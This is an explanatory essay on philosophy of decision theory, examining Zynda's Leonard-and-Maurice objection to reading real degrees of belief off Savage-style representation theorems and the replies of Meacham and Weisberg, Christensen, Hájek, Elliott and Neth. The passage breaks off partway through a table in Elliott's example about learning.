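# Zynda's objection to reading real degrees of belief off representation theorems

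## How can the same preferences fit two different sets of beliefs?

Zynda's objection concerns the inference from what people prefer to what they believe. Decision theorists have proved that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if she had degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability and used them to pick the act that is best on average. In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, Lyle Zynda (2000) pointed out that the same preferences fit equally well with degrees of belief that break those laws, so the proof alone doesn't show which kind she really has.

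Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, describe a tradition of philosophers who use these theorems to explain what degrees of belief are and to justify probabilism, the view that rational degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. Zynda's objection bears on both uses, though he aimed it mainly at the attempt to justify probabilism.

### What Savage proved

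Decision theorists describe a choice in terms of states, outcomes and acts. States are possible ways the world could turn out that are outside the chooser's control, outcomes are the things she cares about for their own sake, and acts are what she chooses between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to bring an umbrella. The states are rain and no rain, the acts are taking the umbrella and leaving it, and each combination of act and state gives an outcome. Her preferences are a ranking of the acts, with ties allowed.

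Now put numbers in. Carrying an umbrella in the rain is worth 6 to her, and carrying a useless one on a dry day is worth 4. Going without is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry. These numbers are utilities, measures of how much she values each outcome. Her credence in something is her degree of belief in it, that is, how confident she is that it is true, and her credence in rain is 0.3. The expected utility of an act f is the sum, over the possible states, of the probability of the state times the utility of what f yields there:

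EU(f) = Σ p(s) × u(f(s))

Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 4 = 4.6. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7, so an expected utility maximiser leaves it at home. A combination rule is a formula that turns credences and utilities into a ranking of acts. Expected utility is the familiar one, but there are many others, and much of what follows depends on that.

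A representation theorem goes in the opposite direction, from the ranking to the numbers. The best known is the one the American statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2017) lists the four ingredients he began with: states, consequences (his word for outcomes), acts and a preference relation over the acts. He assumed no probabilities or utilities, and laid down seven postulates about the preferences. The agent must be able to rank any two acts, and her ranking must not run in circles. States in which two acts give the same result must not affect which of the two she prefers (Savage's "sure-thing principle"). Swapping a worse consequence for a better one should, roughly, improve an act. The remaining postulates include some technical ones about how rich the set of events is.

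The link from preference to belief is a comparison of bets. Suppose the agent can have a good prize if it rains and a poor one otherwise, or the same good prize if her train is late and the same poor one otherwise. If she would rather bet on the rain, Savage counts her as thinking rain the more likely. His postulates ensure that these comparisons add up to a consistent ranking of events, and that one can divide the world into any number of equally likely pieces. Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, sketches how the number then comes out. Cut the world into n such pieces, find the largest number of them that are together no likelier than rain, and divide by n. As n grows, the fraction closes in on a limit, and that limit is the probability of rain. Neth compares it to measuring the area of a shape by counting squares on ever finer graph paper. (Two states of the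 weather are of course far too few for this. Savage needed infinitely many, so one has to think of the umbrella as a small corner of a much larger ranking.)

*A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) restates the result that for any agent who satisfies the postulates, there is exactly one probability function p that, with some utility function u, reproduces her preferences by expected utility. Only the scale and zero point of the utility function are free. One can multiply every utility by the same positive number and add a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, without changing any preference. *On rereading Savage* (2021) describes an agent who satisfies the axioms as behaving "as if" she had this probability and this utility, though in principle she need not be aware of either.

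Savage proved that exactly one probability function yields these preferences when the agent combines it with her utilities by the expected utility formula. His result covers only probability functions used with that formula, so it doesn't settle whether some other measure of belief, used with a different formula, would give the same ranking of acts.

The dependence on the formula is easier to see in an older method, which the philosopher Frank Ramsey devised in 1926. Suppose the walker is indifferent between a prize of utility 3 for certain and a bet that gives her 10 if it rains and 0 if it does not. If she maximises expected utility, then 3 = 10 × p(rain), so her credence in rain is 0.3. Without that assumption, her indifference does not determine a credence. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, defends Ramsey against the charge of assuming what he needed to prove. Bradley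 argues that Ramsey's task was to measure belief given a theory of action, and that all measurement requires some theory. But Ramsey also wanted to conclude that probability is the logic of partial belief, and Bradley concedes that the lack of an argument for the formula weakens the case for that conclusion.

Representation theorems have other, milder kinds of looseness, which Zynda set aside. In Richard Jeffrey's system, where acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, preferences do not determine a single probability function. Suppose someone has credence 0.5 in rain and assigns value −1 to news of rain and +1 to news of a dry day. By the conversion formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person with credence 0.4 in rain and values of −1.5 and +1 has the same preferences. The two descriptions disagree even about whether rain is as likely as not. Such disagreement is unavoidable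 in Jeffrey's system because, as Steele and Stefánsson (2020) observe in *Notes to Decision Theory*, two probability functions on an infinite domain that order all propositions alike are the same function. Incomplete preferences bring another kind of looseness. A person who cannot rank a career as a doctor against one as a rock star, to use Neth's example, may have preferences that fit several assignments of numbers. So may a person whose credence in rain is no more definite than somewhere between 0.2 and 0.4.

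This need not worry a probabilist much, because the candidates are all probability functions. The agent's credences therefore obey the laws of probability whichever candidate is right.

### From the theorem to probabilism

Zynda set out the argument he was attacking as three premises and a conclusion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows his formulation, with some changes to bring in utilities. Without those changes it runs:

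- *Representability.* If a person's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory, then it is possible to represent her as having credences that obey the laws of probability.
- *The Rationality Condition.* The axioms that rational preferences must satisfy are those of expected utility theory.
- *The Reality Condition.* If it is possible to represent a person as having credences that obey the laws of probability, then she really has such credences.
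- *Conclusion.* If a person's credences do not obey the laws of probability, then she violates at least one axiom of rational preference.

The argument is valid. Suppose someone's credences violate the laws of probability. By the Reality Condition, she cannot be represented as having credences that obey them. By Representability, her preferences therefore violate an axiom of expected utility theory. By the Rationality Condition, the axioms of that theory are axioms of rational preference, so she has an irrational preference.

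Savage and others proved Representability, and nobody disputes the mathematics, but the Rationality Condition is disputed. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pattern of choice that many people find natural. They prefer a guaranteed million dollars to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of one million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. No assignment of utilities allows both preferences to maximise expected utility, and philosophers still argue about whether the pattern is irrational. Zynda's objection does not depend on whether it is, because he targets the Reality Condition. His objection applies even to an agent who satisfies every axiom and is right to do so.

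Stated plainly, the premise looks weak. Meacham and Weisberg remark that one could represent a cash machine as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic, but that doesn't make it one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, an expected utility maximiser, is hit on the head and wakes with the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty, but with the same preferences as before. Because his preferences haven't changed, the theorem still assigns him his old probabilities and utilities, which he no longer has.

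A defender of the Reality Condition could reply to the Holmes case that no one's preferences could conflict with their beliefs and desires in that way. If a man is confident that some course of action will endanger a woman, and wants her endangered, how can he steadily prefer the course that keeps her safe? Meacham and Weisberg answer that anyone who rules the case out on these grounds is adding an assumption about how minds work, which the theorem does not supply. That seems right, but the case is still a strange one to rely on heavily. In Zynda's example, belief, desire and preference fit together perfectly, only by a different formula, so the example doesn't depend on such a conflict being possible.

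### Leonard and Maurice

Zynda's two characters are called Leonard and Maurice, presumably after Savage and Allais. (Zynda's Maurice does not have Allais's preferences, however. He satisfies all of the axioms.) The two men have the same preferences and put the same utilities on outcomes. Leonard is the agent of the textbooks, with credences that are probabilities and a habit of maximising expected utility. Maurice's confidence follows what Zynda calls a believability ranking, b, which runs from 1 for what he is sure is false to 10 for what he is sure is true. It stands in a simple relation to Leonard's probabilities:

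b = 9p + 1

A probability function gives 1 to what is certain and never gives less than 0, and the probability that one or other of two incompatible events happens is the sum of their probabilities. Maurice's ranking obeys three parallel axioms:

1. b(E) = 10 if E is certain.
2. b(E) ≥ 1 for every event E.
3. If A and B cannot both happen, then b(A or B) = b(A) + b(B) − 1.

Zynda uses a fair die to show that Maurice's believability function, b, is not additive. Leonard gives each face a probability of 1/6, and an even number 1/2. Maurice gives each face a believability of 9 × 1/6 + 1 = 2.5, and an even number 9 × 1/2 + 1 = 5.5. The believabilities of two, four and six add up to 7.5, which is 2 more than the believability of an even number. So b violates the laws of probability in more ways than having a maximum of 10 instead of 1.

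Maurice needs a combination rule to go with these beliefs. Where Leonard computes expected utility, Maurice computes a valuation:

V(f) = Σ [b(s) × u(f(s)) − u(f(s))]

For each state, he multiplies the state's believability by the outcome's utility, then subtracts that utility. He prefers the act with the higher total. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a later paper that builds on Zynda's example, gives a short proof that this rule produces the same preferences as maximizing expected utility. The proof collects the terms and then replaces b(s) with 9p(s) + 1.

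V(f) = Σ (b(s) − 1) × u(f(s))
= Σ 9p(s) × u(f(s)) = 9 × EU(f)

Maurice's valuation of an act is always nine times Leonard's expected utility for it. Multiplying all the scores by nine doesn't change their order, so the two men rank all acts the same way.

Suppose Leonard and Maurice both face the walker's decision. Leonard's probability for rain is 0.3, so Maurice's believability is 3.7 for rain and 7.3 for a dry day. For taking the umbrella, Maurice gets (3.7 × 6 − 6) + (7.3 × 4 − 4) = 16.2 + 25.2 = 41.4. For leaving it, he gets (3.7 × 0 − 0) + (7.3 × 10 − 10) = 63. Leonard's figures for the same two options were 4.6 and 7. Both men get a higher figure for leaving the umbrella at home, so both leave it.

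Maurice's rule needs the subtraction because without it his preferences would depend on how finely he divided up the possibilities. Suppose a taxi is also available, worth 7.2 whatever the weather. Leonard prefers the taxi, which scores 7.2 against 7 for walking without the umbrella. If Maurice put his believabilities into Leonard's formula, walking without the umbrella would score 7.3 × 10 = 73. If he treated "rain or no rain" as a single certain event, the taxi would score 10 × 7.2 = 72, and he would walk. If he counted rain and no rain separately, it would score 3.7 × 7.2 + 7.3 × 7.2 = 79.2, and he would ride. With the subtraction, the taxi scores 64.8 on either way of counting and walking scores 63, so he agrees with Leonard again. Expected utility requires an additive measure of belief, and Maurice's believabilities are additive only after 1 is subtracted from each.

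Maurice's beliefs do not make him overpay for bets, and a bookmaker could exploit him only if he could exploit Leonard too. Suppose a ticket pays 6 units of utility if the die lands on an even number and nothing otherwise. Maurice's valuation of it is (5.5 − 1) × 6 = 27. His valuation of a sure gain of x is 9x, so the ticket is worth a sure 3 to him, as it is to Leonard. A ticket that pays the same on a single face has a valuation of (2.5 − 1) × 6 = 9 and is worth a sure 1. Three of those, on two, four and six, are worth 3 in all, the same as the ticket on an even number, even though his believabilities for the three faces do not add up to his believability for an even number.

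Collecting more choices will not help either. Savage's ranking covers every act one can make up by assigning outcomes to states, including a vast number that nobody will ever face, and the proof holds for all of them. Ramsey's method also fails to distinguish the two men. Maurice, like Leonard, is indifferent between a sure 3 and a bet that pays 10 if it rains. An observer who assumes that Maurice maximises expected utility will calculate a credence of 0.3. An observer who assumes that he follows the valuation rule will set (b − 1) × 10 equal to 9 × 3 and get b = 3.7. Both measurements are correct given the rule assumed, but Maurice's indifference does not show which rule he follows.

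Other numbers would work as well as nine and one. Multiplying p by any positive number and adding any nonzero constant gives another non-additive measure of belief, which fits the same preferences if the valuation rule subtracts the utilities multiplied by that constant. So if being representable as having certain credences were enough for really having them, as the Reality Condition says, Maurice would have probabilities, believabilities and any number of other degrees of belief. A defender of the condition has to explain why we should take only the probabilistic representation literally. Zynda thought that this would take considerations from outside the theorem, such as simplicity, unless one settled for a less than fully realist or a purely qualitative notion of belief.

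Maurice has a belief function that is not a probability function, and he follows a rule that is not expected utility. Zynda's result is therefore not that one set of preferences fits two probability functions, though it is commonly summarised that way. Under Savage's axioms and the expected utility rule, only one probability function fits, and Zynda never suggested otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy correctly says that an agent who can be represented as maximising expected utility with probabilistic credences can also be represented as failing to maximise it, with credences that violate the probability calculus. Both the beliefs and the rule have to change, since using believabilities with Leonard's rule would produce the muddle over the taxi. One can also fit a second probability function to the same preferences by letting the utility of an outcome vary with the state in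 which it occurs, but that is a different construction from Zynda's.

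## What did Zynda conclude, and why do Meacham and Weisberg reject his solution?

Zynda is a moderate probabilist, and he did not conclude that probabilism is false. He wanted to know what one would have to believe about the mind for the argument from Savage's theorem to succeed. The answer depends on what a credence is, and he distinguished four views on that question.

An eliminativist thinks that credences don't exist and that a good theory of the mind will do without them. The case of Leonard and Maurice doesn't trouble her, because she thinks neither description is true of anyone. But she has no interest in probabilism either, since on her view there are no credences for it to govern. An antirealist doesn't believe in credences as mental states, but she keeps them as a tool for describing and predicting choices. She can describe both men with probabilities because the calculations are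 easier, without having to claim that this description is truer than the one with believabilities.

The other two views are kinds of realism. Weak realists hold that credences and utilities are real but are logical constructions out of preferences, much as a team's league position is constructed from its results. Two people with the same preferences therefore have the same credences. Weak realists must then say that Leonard and Maurice have the same beliefs, and explain which features of the two descriptions belong to the men and which come only from the numbers used to represent them. Strong realists hold that credences, utilities and preferences are separate mental states that interact. Leonard and Maurice could then have quite different minds that produce the same preferences, and the theorem gives strong realists no reason to think that any given person is like Leonard.

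### A closed box and a box with parts

Zynda contrasted two kinds of system to show why the choice between these views matters. One is a closed box that takes in acts and produces a ranking of them, and nothing else about the box matters. Leonard's box and Maurice's box give the same output for every input, so on this picture there is no point in asking which of them uses probabilities.

The other system has one module that stores beliefs, another that stores utilities, and a third that combines them into a ranking. We can therefore ask not only what the system outputs but also what would happen if a module were moved from one such system to another. Suppose Maurice keeps his combining module but receives Leonard's belief module, so that probabilities go into a rule designed for believabilities. In a footnote, Zynda gives a case in which the resulting system scores one act at −3.5 and another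 at −2.5. It therefore ranks the second act higher, even though the first dominates it, meaning that the first does better whatever happens.

Two equally likely states are enough to produce those scores. Let the dominant act have utilities of 4 and 3 in the two states, and the dominated act 3 and 2. Maurice's rule then gives:

Dominant act: (0.5 × 4 − 4) + (0.5 × 3 − 3) = −3.5
Dominated act: (0.5 × 3 − 3) + (0.5 × 2 − 2) = −2.5

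When the rule uses probabilities, it multiplies each utility by p − 1, which is never positive, so improving an outcome can never raise an act's score and will usually lower it. Believabilities avoid this problem because the multiplier is then b − 1, which is never negative.

A strong realist can take this as a sign that the two belief modules really are different, since one works in Maurice and the other doesn't. The example doesn't quite prove it, because a Celsius thermometer wired to a thermostat that expects Fahrenheit will also make the system malfunction, even though the thermometer measures the temperature correctly. But the example does show that anyone who believes in separate modules must accept that there is more to know about an agent than her ranking of acts.

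### The realist's two ways out

A realist who wants to keep the argument for probabilism can try to show that Leonard's description is better than its rivals on other grounds, as scientists often do when choosing between theories. It may be simpler, or more useful for explaining things other than choice, such as learning from evidence. But the strong realist needs simplicity to be a guide to how people's minds work, and Maurice's rule is only one subtraction longer than Leonard's. It would be surprising if so small a difference settled which description is true of someone's mind.

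The alternative is to deny that the descriptions conflict, and to count as real only what they have in common. Decision theorists already treat utilities this way, and don't ask whether an outcome is really worth 6 or 60. Zynda proposed to treat credences the same way. He insisted that doing so consistently means considering not just probabilities and believabilities but every measure of belief that yields the same preferences when combined in some way with some measure of value. These measures do not all add up as probabilities do, but he argued that they all put events in the same order of confidence. The concept of degree of belief therefore becomes, in his words, "a purely ordinal notion".

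Zynda preferred this solution because he agreed with the philosopher Patrick Maher that attributions of probability and utility are "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences". If that is their whole purpose, two attributions that interpret the preferences equally well can't disagree about any further fact. On this view, we can keep using probabilities for convenience, as long as we don't mistake the numbers for features of the mind.

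What remains of probabilism is a set of constraints on the order, which the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti had formulated. Meacham and Weisberg list them as follows:

- Tautologies are more likely than contradictions.
- Nothing is more likely than a tautology or less likely than a contradiction.
- Adding the same further possibility to each of two events leaves the likelier one still the likelier, provided that the addition can't happen together with either of them.

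Maurice meets these constraints. For a fair die, his believability is 4 for "two or four" and 2.5 for "one". Adding the possibility of a six to each raises them to 5.5 and 4, so the order stays the same. The constraints still exclude some theories, such as Dempster–Shafer theory, which allows a person who lacks evidence to have little belief in a claim and little in its negation too. So Zynda could say that the theorem does support a qualitative norm for belief, which applies to Leonard and Maurice alike.

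### Can preferences define belief?

Meacham and Weisberg think Zynda gave up too much, but they agree with him that the standard argument fails. They criticize the use of representation theorems, whether to define credences or to justify norms.

Both uses need a premise connecting the numbers in the theorem with actual people's states of mind, as their case of Holmes with Moriarty's beliefs was meant to show. If the premise is that people's preferences satisfy the axioms and that the resulting numbers are their credences and utilities, it implies that people maximise expected utility, and there is plenty of evidence that they don't. For example, many of us will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. One can always rescue the hypothesis by supposing that people have a special love of bargains, but if utility includes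 every impulse and bias that affects a choice, it no longer measures what a person wants, only whatever remains of her preferences after belief is factored out.

Weakening the premise doesn't help much. If it says only that people approximately maximise expected utility, other theories, such as cumulative prospect theory, describe them more accurately. The premise could instead say only what people's credences would be if their preferences satisfied the axioms, but then no evidence counts for or against it. Meacham and Weisberg compare it to the claim that perfect utilitarians would have no bodily desires. Such people might lack those desires, but they might instead have very strong wills, or feel friendship for every sentient being. There are likewise many ways to have preferences that satisfy the axioms, including Maurice's.

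Another difficulty is that beliefs do much besides guide choices. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, points out that a man grows more afraid as he becomes more confident that there is a stranger in the house, and that patients' confidence in a pill can improve their health even if the pill is a placebo. An athlete may perform badly because he is confident that he will fail. If we define belief only by its effect on preferences, it is a mystery why the same state should have these other effects. If we define it by all its effects, the description that best fits a person's preferences may not best fit everything else about her.

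Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek extended the point in 2007 with the example of a Zen monk who is indifferent to everything. He is still more confident of some things than of others, but he has no preferences from which to construct these degrees of belief. Savage's postulates exclude him because they require the agent to prefer at least one act to another. His indifference can still be represented as maximizing expected utility if every outcome has the same utility, but then every probability function fits equally well.

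The monk is a serious problem for the weak realist, who thinks that credences are constructed out of a person's actual preferences, but less of a problem for views that connect the two more loosely. In *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, Elliott (2024) favours an account on which numerical credences get their meaning from the way beliefs and desires together produce preferences, and he separates that question from how an observer could discover the numbers. He also thinks of degrees of belief as implicit attitudes, which can play their causal role without the person being aware of it. This leaves room to reply that a belief can have a causal role even when it has no visible effect. The monk's belief that it will rain would have sent him indoors if he had minded getting wet. Christensen anticipated a reply of this sort and asked why one should insist on it, since such a being might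 be unable to acquire desires, or might lose its beliefs in acquiring them. The defender then has to appeal to what such beliefs typically do in other minds, so the monk's own preferences play no part in the defence.

### Can the theorem justify a norm?

Someone may grant all this and still hope to show that people *ought* to have probabilistic credences and maximise expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg reply with an example. Jones has a glass of single malt whisky in front of him, and drinking it has the highest expected utility of all his options, but he pours it down the sink. If rationality required only that we could *describe* Jones as an expected utility maximiser, he would have done nothing wrong, as long as his other preferences fitted those of someone who maximises expected utility and disapproves of whisky. Yet he has made a bad choice by his own credences and utilities.

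To criticise Jones, one needs the premise that an agent who fits the description really has the credences and utilities it attributes to her. This is Zynda's Reality Condition, extended to cover utilities, and Meacham and Weisberg pose a dilemma about it. If the premise is an empirical claim, nobody has evidence for it, because it concerns agents who satisfy the axioms perfectly and psychologists have never observed one. If it is a stipulation about how to use the words "credence" and "utility", the norm becomes trivial and can't require anyone to change. People who violate the axioms have no credences or utilities in the stipulated sense, so the norm doesn't apply to them, and people who satisfy the axioms obey it by definition.

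Christensen adds that even a well-confirmed empirical premise would be the wrong kind of support. Even if psychologists discovered that only people with paranoid delusions have preferences consistent enough to satisfy the axioms, it would not follow that being rational requires paranoia.

One might settle for the conclusion that people ought to choose *as if* they were expected utility maximisers. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this only repeats the assumption that people's preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, so the theorem gives no further reason to accept it. This is a fair point about justification, though the theorem may still help show what the axioms involve.

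### Christensen's repair

Christensen proposed replacing the doubtful claim about what credences are with a claim about what a rational person does with them. If she is more confident that it will rain than that the train will be late, she ought to prefer winning a prize if it rains to winning the same prize if the train is late. Savage had treated this link between confidence and preference as a definition, but Christensen makes it a norm, which people can break. Holmes could then have Moriarty's beliefs, though he would be irrational.

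The repaired argument assumes that a rational person's preferences satisfy the axioms and that her credences match her preferences by the rule about prizes. By the theorem, only one probability function matches those preferences, so her credences ought to be that function. The premises are modest, and someone who had never heard of probability theory could find them attractive.

Meacham and Weisberg found the gap. Only one *probability* function matches the preferences, but many other functions match them too. They give an example:

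f(p) = 1/(1 − p) − 2, with f(1) infinite

This function always rises as p rises, so a person whose confidence followed it would stake a prize on the same events as Leonard. A fair die shows how it compares with the other two measures.

| Event | Leonard's probability | Maurice's believability | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible event | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| A two | 1/6 | 2.5 | −0.8 |
| An even number | 1/2 | 5.5 | 0 |
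| Certain event | 1 | 10 | infinite |

The new function violates all three axioms of probability. It has negative values and no finite maximum, and it isn't additive, since the values of the three even faces sum to −2.4 but the value of rolling an even number is 0. Someone with this function can still rank all acts exactly as Leonard does if her combination rule converts each value f back into p, which equals 1 − 1/(f + 2), before multiplying by the utility.

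Maurice, too, obeys Christensen's rule about prizes. Christensen discussed Zynda's example in the same paper, so it is odd that his repair doesn't exclude it. A stronger norm from his separate argument about betting might. Christensen holds that someone who cares only about money, and values every dollar equally, should regard a bet as fair if its odds match her credence. If her credence in an event is 2/3, she should think it fair to risk $2 to win $1 on it. But Christensen defines the matching odds for a credence r as r to 1 − r. Maurice's confidence in the same event is 7, and odds of 7 to −6 make no sense. Applying the norm therefore means assuming that credences run from 0 to 1, which is part of what a probabilist using it against Maurice would have to show.

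### What a mere ranking leaves out

A natural response to these examples is that p, b and f describe the same beliefs on different scales. Meacham and Weisberg argue that anyone who extends this response to every function that ranks the beliefs in the same order must give up all facts about the sizes of credences, including the differences between them and the ratios of those differences. They take this to be exactly Zynda's position, and they think it gives up too much.

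If only the order is real, one can say that someone thinks rain is more likely than snow, but not that she thinks it is *much* more likely. One also cannot say that she is more confident of rain than her neighbour is, because each person's ranking is separate. That makes it hard to explain why she asserts that it will rain and he doesn't.

The sizes of credences also help to explain how people deliberate. People asked to stake a prize on either 2 + 2 = 4 or George W. Bush being an alien don't have to think for long. Choosing between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one takes a little more thought. One option may be more likely than the other in both cases, so a ranking by likelihood alone doesn't explain the difference in time. If two credences are close enough, habit may decide the choice, whereas a bigger gap would override habit.

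Theories of evidence also need the sizes of differences between degrees of belief. The hypothesis that all ravens are black implies that anything that isn't black isn't a raven, so every white shoe fits it. Yet it seems absurd to study ravens by looking at shoes. The usual Bayesian answer is that the shoe does support the hypothesis, but only by a tiny amount. An account that recognises only the order of degrees of belief can't include this answer, because order doesn't determine how much support the shoe gives.

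Zynda could answer that we can keep using numbers in such explanations without believing that they stand for anything, which is close to the view he ended with. Meacham and Weisberg have two replies. First, the reasons for thinking the order real are that it explains behaviour and that people notice by introspection that they are surer of some things than others, and these reasons also support the reality of the sizes. Second, if the difference between a large gap and a small one explains how long somebody deliberates, the numbers must track some difference in her. This seems right, and it is the strongest part of their case against him. But it doesn't restore the argument from the theorem to probabilism, because Maurice can distinguish large gaps from small ones as well as Leonard can.

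Meacham and Weisberg also consider combining Zynda's qualitative credences with Christensen's rule about prizes, to argue only for de Finetti's constraints. This argument avoids the problem of rival functions, since they all preserve the same order. But Meacham and Weisberg object that the constraints are more plausible than the preference axioms used to derive them, so the argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts the constraints.

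Zynda may not have meant to give up sizes at all. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* notes that he never says that only order matters, and suggests that by "purely ordinal" he may have meant something more like "qualitative". Elliott uses "qualitative" for anything that can be described without numbers, and contrasts it with "numerical" rather than with "quantitative". For example, it is a qualitative fact that one plank is as long as two others laid end to end, even though this fact concerns more than order. If Zynda meant "qualitative" in this sense, much of the criticism does not apply to his view. In any case, a rich enough ranking of events may recover some of the sizes.

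Zynda's procedure is harder to defend than his choice of words. If p and b were the only candidates, they would share more than an order. On both measures, the step from a two to an even number is twice the step from an impossible event to a two, so one could still compare the sizes of the gaps. On f, the first step is four times the second. Zynda says to consider *every* measure that fits the preferences, which includes f, so that comparison is lost. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* shows that if the utility of an outcome may vary with the state in which it occurs, the same preferences also fit probability functions that disagree about which of two events is more likely. Taken literally, Zynda's instruction would therefore leave the weak realist without even the order of confidence that Zynda wanted to keep.

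## Are the rival descriptions really different, or only different scales?

20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. Maurice's b = 9p + 1 has the same form as the formula that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so Leonard's 0.3 for rain and Maurice's 3.7 may be the same degree of confidence on different scales. Zynda himself mentioned the comparison with temperature.

Alan Hájek answered this suggestion in 2008 with what he called a "flat-footed" reply. Probabilists say that rational credences obey Kolmogorov's laws of probability, which require additivity. Since b isn't additive, it isn't a probability function. Hájek granted that one could define a broader probabilism that accepts any rescaled probability function with a suitably adjusted combination rule. But that isn't the usual definition, and he thought anyone using the broader one should say so.

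Elliott responds in his undated draft *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* that credences are states of a person, probably patterns of connection in the brain, rather than numbers. Only functions that assign numbers can obey Kolmogorov's laws, so probabilism must mean that a rational person's credences have a structure that some probability function accurately represents. Maurice's credences may have such a structure even though b represents them too, just as a plank can be both 2 metres and 200 centimetres long. Hájek's answer needs the further premise that credences have at most one correct numerical description, and few decision theorists believe that about utilities. Elliott seems right about this, but he still has to explain which descriptions represent the same credences.

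### Why the order of events is not enough

Two descriptions that put events in the same order of likelihood may still disagree, because expected utility theory needs more than that order. Elliott shows this with a simple choice in his 2024 book. Suppose someone values every dollar equally and can have either $1 if it rains or $2 if it stays dry. If her credence in rain is c, the first bet is worth c to her and the second is worth 2(1 − c), so she should prefer the first when c is greater than 2/3.

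Suppose two people have credences of 0.6 and 0.7 in rain and no opinions about anything else. They rank the events the same way, since both consider rain more likely than no rain. Each must choose between a bet that pays 1 unit of utility if it rains and a bet that pays 2 if it doesn't. The bets have expected utilities of 0.6 and 0.8 for the first person, so she bets on a dry day, and 0.7 and 0.6 for the second, so she bets on rain. If their credences differ only in notation, expected utility theory can't explain why they choose differently.

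The two credences also fall on opposite sides of the threshold on Maurice's scale, where they become believabilities of 6.4 and 7.3 and his valuation rule puts the threshold at 7. Someone exactly at the threshold has probabilities of 2/3 for rain and 1/3 for no rain, so she is twice as confident of rain. Her believabilities are 7 and 4, and she is still indifferent between the same two bets, although 7 is not twice 4. So the ratio between two credences can matter to her choices even on a scale where you can't find it by dividing one number by the other.

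### Getting sizes from comparisons

Comparativists think an order can contain more than this example suggests. They hold that the basic facts about belief are comparisons, such as thinking rain likelier than snow, and that the numbers only summarise them. Stefánsson (2016) defends this view in *What Is ‘Real’ in Probabilism?* and argues that the fundamental norm of probabilism applies to comparative beliefs. His position is close to Zynda's, but a comparativist need not accept Meacham and Weisberg's complaint that such a position gives up the sizes of credences.

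Comparisons alone are enough to define "twice as likely". If C and D can't both happen, and a person thinks each is exactly as likely as B, then she thinks A is twice as likely as B when she thinks A is exactly as likely as "C or D". For a fair die, an even number is three times as likely as a one, because it covers three separate results, each as likely as a one. That ratio holds for anyone who orders the events as Leonard does, whether her numbers follow p, b or Meacham and Weisberg's f.

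Comparativists can treat the two bettors in the same way. If both also have opinions about a fair ten-sided die, the person with a credence of 0.6 in rain thinks rain exactly as likely as a roll of six or less, while the person with 0.7 thinks rain more likely than that. Their rankings of events by likelihood now differ, so a comparativist can say that the first list of events was too short to show how their beliefs differed.

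Neth proved that comparisons can determine a whole probability function, without assuming that the agent maximises expected utility. His theorem concerns only bets with two prizes, one better than the other. The agent must prefer some outcome to another, and must be able to rank all bets that have the same two prizes without cycles. Which event she would rather bet on can't depend on what the prizes are. She must like a bet no more than getting its better prize for certain, and no less than getting its worse prize for certain. Adding the same further way of winning to two bets must not change which she prefers. If the set of events is also rich enough, exactly one probability function orders the events as she does.

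These conditions leave room for a good deal of irrationality. Neth cites an experiment by Michael Birnbaum and Juan Navarrete in which people chose between two lotteries:

- a 5 per cent chance of $12, a 5 per cent chance of $14 and a 90 per cent chance of $96
- a 10 per cent chance of $12, a 5 per cent chance of $90 and an 85 per cent chance of $96

The first gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given sum, and a better chance of reaching some sums, but most subjects chose the second. No expected utility maximiser who prefers more money to less would do that. Neth's conditions don't exclude such people, because they don't cover lotteries with three prizes. They also don't exclude people with Allais's preferences.

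The theorem avoids one of Zynda's difficulties because it doesn't depend on choosing between Leonard's combination rule and Maurice's. It still assumes that people would rather stake a prize on what they think likelier. It also shows that p is unique only among probability functions, so b fits the same order equally well. Neth can accept this because he favours treating comparative probability as psychologically real and the numbers as a device for talking about it. *Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Probability* separates the task of finding a theorem on which p at least reflects the agent's comparative confidence from the further task of finding one on which the ratios in p are also meaningful. The usual expected utility theorems don't guarantee that p meets either condition.

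### When there are too few events

Neth takes his richness condition from Savage. It requires that if someone thinks A is more likely than B, the world can be divided so finely that she still thinks A is more likely than the union of B and any one of the pieces. Savage argued that coin tosses can provide such a division. If a coin is tossed enough times, each particular sequence of heads and tails is so improbable that adding it to B doesn't change the comparison. But no finite set of states satisfies the condition, and a person who has never thought about long runs of coin tosses surely has some degrees of belief.

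With only a few events, ranking them by likelihood may not determine the numerical credences. Suppose somebody thinks the favourite in a three-horse race is likelier to win than the other two together, and the second horse is likelier to win than the third. Her credence in the favourite could be 2/3 or 3/4. On the first description, she thinks the favourite is twice as likely to win as the other two together, and on the second, three times as likely.

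Elliott gives a case that also affects learning. Two people divide the world into the same four possibilities and give them these probabilities:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| The other | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

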